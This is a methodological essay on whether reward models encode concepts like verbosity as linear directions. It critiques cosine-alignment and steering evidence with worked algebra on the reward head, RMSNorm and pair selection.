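# Do Reward Models Represent Concepts Linearly? Evidence from Steering and Cosine Alignment

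## What reward models are and what it means to represent a concept linearly

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how much a person would like the response. Chatbot developers use these scores in training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more answers like those that scored well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers also use the scores after training, sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Either way, a quirk in the scores affects the answers. For example, if a reward model gives extra credit for length, a language model trained against it learns to pad its answers.

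Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know how a reward model computes its score. In particular, they ask whether the model represents concepts such as "this answer is long-winded" or "this answer agrees with the user" in some simple form. The simplest candidate is a direction in the space of the network's internal vectors, where moving further along the direction means more of the concept. Much of the evidence comes from two measurements. Cosine alignment measures the angle between such a direction and the weights that produce the score. In steering, a researcher pushes an internal vector along the direction and measures how the score changes. How much either can show depends on how reward models learn and what their last layer does.

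### Training on preferences

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label for the one that a human judge, or another AI model, preferred. To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a statistical model of contests, the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

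P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores make the contest a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training then looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

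The loss is 0.69 for a tie, 0.13 when the model ranks a pair correctly by 2 points, and 2.13 when it ranks a pair incorrectly by 2 points. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome, so pairs that it already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect.

Only the difference between two scores enters this formula. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and training doesn't guarantee that a poem scored 7 is as good as a proof scored 7. Doubling all the scores does change the loss, because it widens the gaps between them and makes every prediction more confident. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes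 the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and the resulting model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measure.

Each label also records only which answer won, not whether the losing answer was too long, rude, or wrong. The labels can look the same whether judges favor long answers for their length or the long answers in the data happen to be better. So we can't tell just from how a reward model was trained whether it contains anything like a concept of verbosity.

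### From tokens to a score

Most reward models are built from ordinary language models. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer, the reward head, that has a single output. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the result an explicit reward model. They contrast it with implicit reward models, which need no new layer because any language model already defines a reward. Questions about the reward head's direction concern explicit reward models.

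The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long vector. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open model, the vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of this process. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer has two steps, both of which take input from the stream and add their output back to it. The attention step moves information between tokens, and the MLP step then transforms the vector at each token separately. After the last layer, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with toy models of one or two layers and no MLPs, but large models share this additive structure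 because it is part of the architecture.

The score depends on the stream at one position only, the last token, usually an end-of-text marker. In these networks a token can draw on earlier tokens and never on later ones, so this is the only position that can take in the whole response. Under the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, developers discard the outputs at all other tokens, in training and in use. A final normalisation brings the last token's vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The result is the final hidden state h. The reward head then takes the dot product of h with one fixed weight vector w and adds a constant b:

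r = w·h + b

Since b cancels out of every difference, the loss does not constrain it. The complicated computation all happens before h, and the last step is a weighted sum. For this reason, Nadaf (2026) organises all the tools in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, around w. The normalisation divides the vector by its own size, so the score is linear in h but not quite linear in the stream just before the normalisation. To keep the analysis linear and tractable, Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of w, but leaves it in place when computing actual rewards and acknowledges the resulting mismatch.

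### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013, researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction in the space represented gender.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people had been using "linear representation" in at least three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between all pairs like king and queen lie along a common line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, can recover the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the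 concept and leaves others alone. To connect the three, they define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in that concept. They then prove that if the differences between the word vectors of such pairs share a direction in the model's output layer, the log-odds between the two words of a pair are linear along that direction, which is the relationship a linear probe detects. Steering uses a matching direction on the input side. Adding it raises the probability of the target concept without changing the probability of any concept that can vary independently of it.

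The same paper shows that a model's predictions do not determine the angles between its hidden vectors. Applying an invertible matrix to the hidden vectors and the compensating matrix to the output weights can change the angles while leaving the predictions identical, so training cannot favour one version over the other. In a reward model, the same transformation preserves the dot product of a concept direction with w, but the cosine can take any value of the same sign. For example, two researchers will report different cosines for the same network if one counts the gains of the final normalisation as part of h and the other counts them as part of w. Park and colleagues address this problem with a special inner product under which independent concepts are at right angles, but it relies on the vocabulary of output words. A reward model has no output words, and hence no word pair for "verbose"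 and "concise", so the theorems do not carry over from language models, although the hypothesis does.

Even for language models, the theorems apply only to the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) emphasize this limit in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, because experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all features that a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples, since language models place the days of the week on a circle and, when adding two-digit numbers, arrange the numbers on a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows any given feature to be an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the set of texts.

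Their best example is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The network represented the pieces linearly, but by whose they were rather than by color. A concept can therefore seem nonlinear because the probe tests the wrong description of it. This mistake is easy to make with verbosity, because word count, padding and low information density are different things.

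"Linear" can mean that a vector is a sum of concept directions, or that a linear readout can recover one concept from that vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates these two properties. When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions overlap, so a readout of one concept also picks up some of the others.

### Three claims about verbosity

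Verbosity is a natural test case because length is the best-known bias of reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths and found that length distorted how all five chose between right and wrong answers. An older model built on DeBERTa scored long-winded answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower.

Someone who says that such a model "represents verbosity linearly" could have any of three claims in mind:

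- Decodability: a linear probe can tell verbose responses from concise ones by looking at the model's internal vectors.
- Use: the model's own computation runs its response to verbosity through one direction, so that changing a vector along it has the effect on later layers that real verbosity would have.
- Head readout: the reward head's vector w has a component along the verbosity direction, so that moving h that way changes the score.

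Lee and colleagues distinguish how a model forms a representation from how it uses it. This distinction is necessary for reward models because their final step applies a single known vector to the representation, and researchers can inspect that vector separately from the rest of the network.

A concept can be decodable from h without affecting the score. The underlying language model had to predict when texts end, so h plausibly retains some trace of length. If w is perpendicular to that trace, a probe will find verbosity easily, but the score won't depend on it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a similar case for human preference. On two datasets, a direction fitted to the choices of many users predicted held-out choices better than the reward model's own head did, even though the direction was nearly perpendicular to that head. Part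 of the gain was specific to the dataset, since the direction fitted on one dataset did worse than the head on the other. Still, the activations contained usable information about preference that the head didn't use.

A reward model can use a concept even if its head does not read that concept directly. Suppose layer 12 writes length along a direction v. Layer 20 combines it with a signal that the question was easy and writes the result, "padded", along a different direction. Pushing the layer-12 vector along v then lowers the score, although the cosine between v and w may be zero. A probe can also fail to recover a concept that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision network that counts objects. In its middle layers, swapping certain vectors changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count from them. In its final layer, probes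 read the count well from vectors that no longer affected the answer.

Head readout alone is the easiest case to overlook, because a direction can align with the head's weight vector w without isolating the concept it is named after. Suppose a researcher derives a length direction by comparing long and short answers, but the long answers also explain more. The direction then mixes length with thoroughness, and it may align with w only because of the thoroughness. Adding the direction would raise the score, even though padding an answer with empty phrases would not. Every vector has some angle with w, so the angle alone doesn't show that the researcher's label is right.

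Of these claims, probe accuracy tests only decodability. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of learned components. They ranked the components by alignment with a probe for truthfulness and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 components, though chance would give fewer than one.

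Cosine alignment tests head readout. It compares two fixed vectors without running any responses through the network, so it doesn't show whether real answers vary along the direction. What steering tests depends on the layer. Adding v at h, just before the head, changes the score by a fixed amount per unit whatever v represents, so this also tests head readout. At an earlier layer, the change has to pass through the remaining layers, so the result bears on use, although a large change may produce a vector that ordinary text never would.

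In a removal test, the researcher takes real responses, deletes the component of their activations along v, and checks whether the score gap between padded and concise versions of an answer shrinks. If deleting the component at h closes the gap, the head was getting its length signal through v, but if the gap stays open, other directions carry that signal. Deleting the component at an earlier layer tests whether the rest of the model uses it.

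Linear representation matters in practice because a developer can correct a bias that occupies one direction without retraining the model. The developer estimates the direction from a modest number of paired answers and subtracts it. Fein and colleagues did this with some success for length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, but sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles resisted correction. *HARVE* (2026) applies the correction to w itself. Neither method needs the hypothesis to be strictly true. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering language models requires only roughly linear structure that is stable enough to intervene on. Fein and colleagues also state that they sort biases by whether a linear correction works, not by whether they are linear in a geometric sense. A successful correction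 is therefore only modest evidence about how the model represents the bias, and a failed one may just mean that the researcher estimated the direction poorly.

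## How concept directions are extracted from a reward model

To find a reward model's verbosity direction, a researcher needs some example answers, access to the model's activations and a little arithmetic. Nadaf's library automates the usual procedure:

1. Build contrast pairs. For each prompt, write one response that has the concept and one that lacks it, such as a verbose and a concise answer to the same question.
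2. Choose a layer and a token. The default is the last layer and the last token, because the reward head takes its input there.
3. Run both responses through the model, record an activation vector for each, and subtract the concise one from the verbose one.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs.
5. Divide the average by its length, which leaves a unit vector v.

Each pair contributes one response to either side, so the average of the differences is also the difference of the averages. If m₊ is the mean activation of the verbose answers and m₋ the mean activation of the concise ones, then

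v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.

Fein and colleagues chose this method, the difference of means, because it was the best at detecting concepts in AxBench, a benchmark of such methods for language models.

Subtracting within pairs removes whatever the two answers have in common, including the question. The difference for pair i is a + c + eᵢ, where a is the effect of the concept, c is the effect of anything else that differs systematically between the two sides, and eᵢ is the effect of differences particular to that pair. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the eᵢ term by a factor of √n. This can take many pairs because eᵢ can vary in thousands of dimensions. If a typical eᵢ is ten times as long as a, the average over 20 pairs has a cosine of only about 0.4 with a, and the average over 500 pairs has a cosine of about 0.9. *HARVE* starts with about 20 pairs for each direction and keeps nine on average.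 Fein and colleagues set aside 500 examples from each of three benchmarks and 1,172 from a fourth. Adding pairs does not shrink c, which depends on how the researcher wrote the pairs.

The choice of layer varies between papers. Fein and colleagues and *HARVE* use the vector that enters the reward head, while Nadaf's default is the residual stream after the last layer, before the final normalisation. Researchers can also compute the cosine between w and a direction from an earlier layer, but this doesn't account for how later layers process the direction.

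Normalising discards the length of the average difference, which Nadaf's library saves as a "separability" score. The name overstates what the length measures, because two groups can have distant means and still overlap if the activations within each group vary even more.

### Three formulas, two directions

With the same pairs, a researcher could instead train a classifier and use its weights as the direction. A logistic probe looks for the weights u and constant u₀ that best predict each label yᵢ (+1 for verbose, −1 for concise). It minimises the average of

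−log σ(yᵢ(u·hᵢ + u₀)),

usually plus a penalty on large weights. An older classifier, the linear discriminant, has an explicit formula:

u = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If both groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the log-odds that an activation comes from a verbose answer are linear in h, with slope u. A logistic probe with enough data then finds the same direction as the discriminant. Both directions are the difference of means multiplied by Σ⁻¹, which reduces the weight on directions where activations vary a lot for reasons other than verbosity.

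The effect can be large. Suppose that h had only two coordinates, that verbose answers averaged (1.5, 0) and that concise ones averaged (−1.5, 0). Within each group, let the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. These numbers come from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, who used them for brain recordings. The difference of means is (3, 0), so v = (1, 0). The discriminant is

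Σ⁻¹(3, 0) ≈ (7.1, 14.3),

which points along (1, 2). The two directions are 63 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.45.

The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so on its own it carries no information about verbosity. The discriminant still gives it twice the weight of the first because the two coordinates have negative covariance. When the first is high by chance, the second tends to be low, so adding the second cancels some of the chance variation. This reduces the variance within each group from 1.02 to 0.42, while the gap between the group averages stays at 3. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate labels 93% of answers correctly, and the discriminant labels 99% correctly.

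The discriminant formula often can't be applied directly to a real reward model. Twenty pairs give only 40 activations in perhaps 4,096 dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. A logistic probe can usually separate so few points perfectly in infinitely many directions, and the regularization penalty determines which one it returns. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that classifier-based directions are sensitive to the penalty and the random seed, particularly when data are scarce. In its two-dimensional simulation, the true concept direction stays fixed while the noise rotates. The classifier's direction moved away from the concept direction as it compensated for the noise, while a direction based on covariance with the label recovered the concept direction precisely.

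### Reading a signal and finding its trace

Both kinds of vector are valid, but they have different uses. Haufe and colleagues wrote their paper because neuroscientists had been treating classifier weights as maps of brain activity. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first is the best way to recover the signal, so the classifier's weights are (1, −1). The signal itself appears only in the first sensor, so its pattern is (1, 0). Reading the weights as a map would wrongly suggest that the signal is also present at the second sensor, which could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

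Haufe and colleagues call the first vector a filter and the second an activation pattern. A filter tells you how to read a signal out of the data, and a pattern tells you what trace the signal leaves in the data. For a single signal, they prove that a filter u has the pattern

a ∝ Cov(h, u·h),

the covariance of each coordinate with the filter's output, taken over all the data. Applied to the discriminant (1, 2) in the example, this gives (2.67, 0), which is the direction of the difference of means again.

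*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) restates the distinction for neural network activations and notes that the two vectors coincide only when activations vary equally in every direction. Strictly, the vectors for any one concept also coincide if the difference of means lies along a principal axis of the covariance, but there's no particular reason to expect that.

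The reward head's weight vector w is a filter, a set of weights for reading a quantity from the activations h. Training fits w to predict preferences, and a good predictor has to cancel irrelevant signals in h, as the weights on the two sensors do. The difference of means for verbosity is a pattern, which describes how h changes with verbosity. Cosine alignment therefore compares the pattern for verbosity with the filter for reward.

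Suppose the head in the two-coordinate example were w = (1, 2), the same as the discriminant. The reward model would then detect only verbosity, and would do so as well as possible, but its cosine with the difference of means would be only 0.45. In higher dimensions, the cosine could be lower. If activations have 100 times as much variance along their most variable axis as along their least variable one, the cosine between the best possible detector and the difference of means can fall to 0.2. If instead w = (2, −1), the cosine is 0.89 with the difference of means and zero with the discriminant, so two researchers using the same model and pairs could report strong alignment or none, depending on which direction they chose.

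The comparison is still useful, because the dot product w·(m₊ − m₋) is exactly the average score gap between verbose and concise answers. But the cosine doesn't measure how similar the concept and the reward are as representations, and a low value is weak evidence that they are mostly unrelated. To compare two quantities of the same kind, a researcher could convert the head into its own pattern, Cov(h, r), and take the cosine between that and the difference of means. For the verbosity detector above, this cosine is 1. The conversion needs no labels, only the activations and scores of many ordinary responses.

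### What the pairs hold fixed

This method assumes that the two sides of each pair differ only in the concept. In practice, the researcher's choice of pairs determines what the direction represents, regardless of what it is called.

Fein and colleagues built their length pairs from grade-school maths problems. They had a language model solve each problem 100 times, took one correct solution, and asked the same model to rewrite it at two or three times the length with the same answer. The originals averaged 171 words and the rewrites 477. Both versions are correct, so correctness can't explain the difference between them. But the instructions also asked for more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context, so the resulting direction mixes length with thoroughness, and perhaps with the style of rewritten text.

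Their hedging pairs are more closely matched. One version reads "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the other is the same sentence with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. Because every pair uses the same phrase, a direction for "contains this phrase" or "is seven words longer" would fit the pairs as well as a direction for uncertainty. Only a test on other text can distinguish these possibilities, and Fein and colleagues ran one when they removed the direction.

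For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues extracted a new length direction instead of using the one from maths problems, and they say that the choice of dataset matters there. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each of 293 prompts, then used the two longest answers to each prompt as positive examples and the two shortest as negative ones. These pairs are closer to how length varies in practice, but they no longer hold quality fixed, because the longest answer may be the most complete or the most rambling. I would be wary of any claim that assumes a reward model has a single length direction.

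Some concepts can't be isolated within a single pair. For example, if a user suggests an answer to a factual question, the response that agrees is correct exactly when the suggestion is correct. A researcher can use correct suggestions in half the pairs and wrong ones in the rest, so that the effect of correctness roughly cancels in the average.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show that an unmatched contrast can be badly misleading. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems, planning to look for signs of good reasoning in a language model's activations. The high-reward attempts had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the low-reward ones, and 99% of them put a final answer in a box, against 69%. A classifier that counted words and phrases, with no access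 to the activations, ranked a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one about 84% of the time. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section were enough to do this 70% of the time, though with a wide margin of error. Much of what looked like good reasoning was only a sign that the solution was finished. Running a word-counting classifier on the contrast pairs would be an easy check for reward models too.

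Matching the length of the responses helps, but their style can still differ. *HARVE* pairs sound legal answers with versions that an AI model rewrote to include one flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat. The flawed versions averaged 1.01 times the length of the originals. The researchers also computed a style direction from other sound answers by subtracting the average of the shortest quarter from the average of the longest quarter. The flaw directions still had a mean cosine of +0.40 with this style direction.

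The paper argues that the style direction reflects polish and elaboration more than length, because movement along it had a mean correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in token count. But the pairs used for this measurement were already matched for length, so there was little variation in length to correlate with. For one model, the flawed answers with invented cases were 44 tokens longer on average, and the correlation there was 0.74.

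### Choosing pairs by their scores

*HARVE* adds a step that changes what the cosine means. For each of eight reward models, the researchers picked the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handled worst. They then kept only the "fooled" pairs, in which the model scored the flawed answer higher, and averaged the flawed-minus-sound differences over those pairs. The table compares the cosine between w and this direction with the cosine from all the pairs.

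| Reward model | Fooled pairs | Cosine with w, all pairs | Cosine with w, fooled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 48 of 77 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 46 of 80 | +0.12 | +0.52 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 43 of 77 | +0.03 | +0.23 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 23 of 79 | −0.21 | +0.20 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 37 of 79 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 33 of 59 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
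| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 30 of 79 | −0.09 | +0.29 |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 21 of 79 | −0.28 | +0.25 |
| Mean | | −0.05 | +0.24 |

*HARVE* interprets the rise from −0.05 to +0.24 as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards. That may be so, but the cosine had to come out positive anyway. In every fooled pair the flawed answer has the higher score. Since r = w·h + b, and b cancels in a difference,

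w·(h_flawed − h_sound) = r_flawed − r_sound > 0.

The dot product of w with the sum of these differences is a sum of positive numbers, and dividing by the lengths of the vectors doesn't change its sign. The cosine is therefore positive for any non-empty set of fooled pairs, regardless of the flaw or the model.

The results in *HARVE* follow this rule. The fooled cosine is positive in all 31 combinations of model and flaw it reports, including 17 where the cosine from all pairs was negative. For the smaller InternLM2 model and answers that retreat into legal disclaimers, using only the 8 fooled pairs instead of all 20 moved the cosine from −0.54 to +0.28. For GRM and missing caveats, all 20 pairs fooled the model, so the cosine stayed at 0.33.

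The average difference would also have a positive cosine with w if the labels were meaningless. For example, we could take two equally good answers to each prompt, label one of them flawed at random, and keep only the pairs in which the "flawed" answer scores higher. With enough such pairs and roughly Gaussian differences, the average difference would point in the direction in which activations tend to move when the reward rises for any reason.

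The cosine computed from all pairs can be positive or negative, but it is still related to the scores. It has the same sign as the average score gap, and in the table it almost always rises with the share of pairs the model ranked incorrectly.

The algebra fixes only the sign of the fooled cosine, so whether its size is informative depends on how large a cosine selection alone would produce. Suppose the differences were pure noise, spread evenly over k dimensions that include w. Averaging nine fooled pairs, about the number *HARVE* had for each flaw, would give a cosine of roughly 0.04 if k were 4,096 and 0.23 if k were 100. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the second figure may be more realistic, and it is almost exactly the reported mean. A researcher could measure the effect of selection directly by applying the same filter to pairs of sound answers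 with random labels.

Nagilla and colleagues had a similar problem. Their two groups of attempts barely separated when they used all 16,384 learned features of the activations, scoring 0.005 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters. The score rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups. They attribute the increase to this selection and don't treat it as evidence about reasoning.

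Choosing fooled pairs makes sense for *HARVE*'s practical aim of finding and removing the part of w that does harm, and the edited heads also did better on test pairs that were not used to choose the directions. The cosines lack a similar check, because the researchers measured alignment with the score on the same pairs they had selected by score.

Held-out pairs that haven't been filtered by score would help show whether a fooled direction is related to the flaw. The researcher would compute v from the fooled training pairs and subtract its component along w, which only restates the score. They would then take new pairs with the same flaw, including pairs the model ranks correctly, and check whether the flawed answers lie consistently further along the remaining part of v. If so, the direction captures something about the flaw that the selection didn't create. Otherwise, it mostly describes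 how this model's scores vary and is named after the flaw only because of the dataset's label.

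## What a linear reward head implies before any experiment

The cosines from fooled pairs had to be positive because of how the head computes a score. The same algebra determines much of what a steering experiment at the head will find, for any reward model and any direction, even one that represents no concept. Results that follow from the formula alone can't be evidence about how a model represents agreement or verbosity, so it helps to work them out first.

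### Slope and cosine are one measurement

Take a response with final hidden state h and add α units of a unit vector v. The new score is

r(h + αv) = w·(h + αv) + b = r(h) + α(w·v).

Because v has length 1, w·v equals ‖w‖cos(v, w), and the reward changes by exactly

Δr = α‖w‖cos(v, w).

For every v, a plot of Δr against α is a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the same for every prompt and response because Δr does not depend on h.

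Suppose w = (3, 4, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0). Then ‖w‖ = 5 and w·v = 3, so the cosine is 0.6 and the slope is 3. Adding 2 units of v raises the reward by 6, and subtracting 2 units lowers it by 6. The direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, chosen with no concept in mind, has a cosine of 0.81 with w and a slope of 4.04, so its line is just as straight and steeper. The direction (0, 0, 1) gives a flat line.

A straight line in this experiment is therefore not evidence about the concept. Only a bug or rounding could make the line crooked. (Nadaf's experiments used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.0625, so some roughness is possible.) The slope gives the same information as the cosine. In the example, the slope is 5 times the cosine for every direction, because ‖w‖ is a constant of the model. Finding that concepts with higher cosines also have steeper slopes confirms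 that the code works, but it doesn't add causal evidence to the observational evidence from the cosines.

### The same push leaves rankings unchanged

Suppose two answers to one prompt have final hidden states A = (2, 1, 0) and B = (1, 1.5, 0), and let b = 0. With w = (3, 4, 0), A scores 10 and B scores 9, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 73% chance of winning. Adding 2v to both gives 16 and 15. The gap is still 1, the probability is still 73%, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer still keeps A. In general,

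(r_A + αw·v) − (r_B + αw·v) = r_A − r_B.

The training loss ignores constant shifts for the same reason. So a steep slope doesn't show that a concept affects which answer wins. It can only do that if the answers differ along v in the first place. Splitting the gap makes this explicit:

r_A − r_B = (w·v) × (v·(A − B)) + the contribution of all directions perpendicular to v.

In the example, A is 1 unit further along v than B, which adds 3 points to the reward gap, and the second coordinate subtracts 2. If A and B had the same first coordinate, v would contribute nothing to the gap, however steep its slope.

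A concept's effect on preferences depends on the slope multiplied by how far real answers differ along the direction. With a slope of 1 and a typical difference of 0.1, the concept moves an otherwise tied comparison from 50% to 52.5%. With a slope of 0.2 and a typical difference of 10, it moves the comparison to 88%. A steering plot shows the slope but not the typical difference. Deleting the component along v can change rankings because, unlike adding a fixed amount, it removes a different amount from each response.

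### Putting the normalisation back

The identity is exact when the researcher adds v after the final normalisation. Nadaf's library adds it to the residual stream after the last layer, so the normalisation comes between the addition and the head. Reward models built on Llama use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a less compute-intensive form of an earlier normalisation. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

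For the rest of this subsection, let h be the stream just before that step, with d coordinates, and let γ be the vector of gains. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the root mean square is

ρ = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = ‖h‖/√d.

Write u = γ⊙w, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The score is then

r = u·h/ρ + b.

Doubling h also doubles ρ, so the length of h has no effect on the score. To find the effect of a small push, differentiate. The derivative of ρ with respect to hᵢ is hᵢ/(dρ), so the quotient rule gives

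∇r = u/ρ − (u·h)h/(dρ³).

Since dρ² = ‖h‖², the second term simplifies once we write ĥ for h scaled to unit length:

∇r = (1/ρ)(I − ĥĥᵀ)(γ⊙w).

The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes the component of a vector along h. Zhang and Sennrich found the same matrix when they worked out how RMSNorm affects training gradients. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (Lei, 2026) describes the normalisation as a filter that absorbs the part of a small change parallel to the vector and passes on the perpendicular part.

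The slope along v at zero dose is now

∇r·v = (1/ρ)[u·v − (u·ĥ)(v·ĥ)].

Unlike in the exact identity, the relevant weight vector here is γ⊙w rather than w, and the slope varies between responses because ρ and ĥ do. If two streams point the same way but one is twice as long, the same small push changes the longer one's score half as much. Applying the same push to two responses can therefore change the gap between their scores and, if the scores are close, which response scores higher. These differences from the exact identity may be minor in practice. If v is nearly perpendicular to h and the streams have similar lengths, the slope is close to ‖u‖cos(u, v)/ρ, and the ratio of slope to cosine is again almost the same for every concept.

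This slope is a directional derivative, and the idea of using one to test a concept comes from work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on pictures that showed a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random pictures. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. For each picture of a zebra, they then computed whether a tiny step along this vector would raise the network's zebra output, and they reported the share of pictures for which it would.

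At a linear reward head, the derivative of the score along v is w·v for every response, so the share of responses whose score rises can only be 0% or 100% (unless w·v is exactly zero, in which case no score changes). A random direction has an even chance of producing 100%, so that result would not be remarkable. The share is informative only when there is a nonlinearity between the point where v is added and the score.

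### Small doses look straight

A derivative describes an infinitesimally small step, while steering takes a finite one. Any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough interval:

r(h + αv) = r(h) + α(∇r·v) + terms of order α² and higher.

What counts as short depends on the length of h, because RMSNorm responds to the proportions of a vector and not to its absolute size. Keep w = (3, 4, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), set every gain to 1 and b to 0, and let h = (0, 30, 40), which has length 50. The exact score after the push is

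r = √3(120 + 3α)/√(2500 + α²).

The table compares it with the straight line that has the correct slope at zero.

| Dose α | Dose as a share of ‖h‖ | Score on the straight line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 4% | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 10% | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| 25 | 50% | 6.75 | 6.04 |
| 50 | 100% | 9.35 | 6.61 |
| 100 | 200% | 14.55 | 6.51 |

The score looks linear for doses from −2 to 2, but over doses up to 100 the same function rises, levels off and starts to fall. At very large doses, the score approaches 5.20 for every response, because normalisation shrinks the original response to almost nothing and v makes up nearly the whole vector.

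Lei bounds the error of a linear approximation to RMSNorm without gains. If the push is 5% as long as the original vector, the error is at most 0.8% of the normalised vector's length, and for a 10% push it is at most 3.7%. These bounds don't depend on the number of dimensions or on what the direction represents. A dose-response plot is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the length of h. Larger doses would test linearity more strictly, but any curvature may still come only from the division by ρ. Running random directions at the same doses would show how much of the shape is due to the normalisation.

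Adding v after the normalisation avoids the bend, but the result is usually a vector that no text could produce. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's outputs all lie on an ellipsoid, and adding v usually moves the vector off it. If the gains are all 1, the ellipsoid is a sphere, with radius 64 for a model with 4,096 coordinates. The score still changes linearly off this surface, but only because the head applies the same linear formula to any vector.

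### How large a cosine chance produces

Since a straight-line result is guaranteed or nearly so, only the size of the cosine is informative in these tests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 can indicate a strong relationship, even though it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees.

If a unit vector v is drawn at random in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely, its cosine with w has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Rotating the coordinates so that w lies along the first axis makes the cosine equal to v's first coordinate. By symmetry, that coordinate averages zero and its square averages 1/d, because the squares of all d coordinates add up to 1. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, use this result to argue that researchers should expect concept directions to be nearly perpendicular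 by default. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

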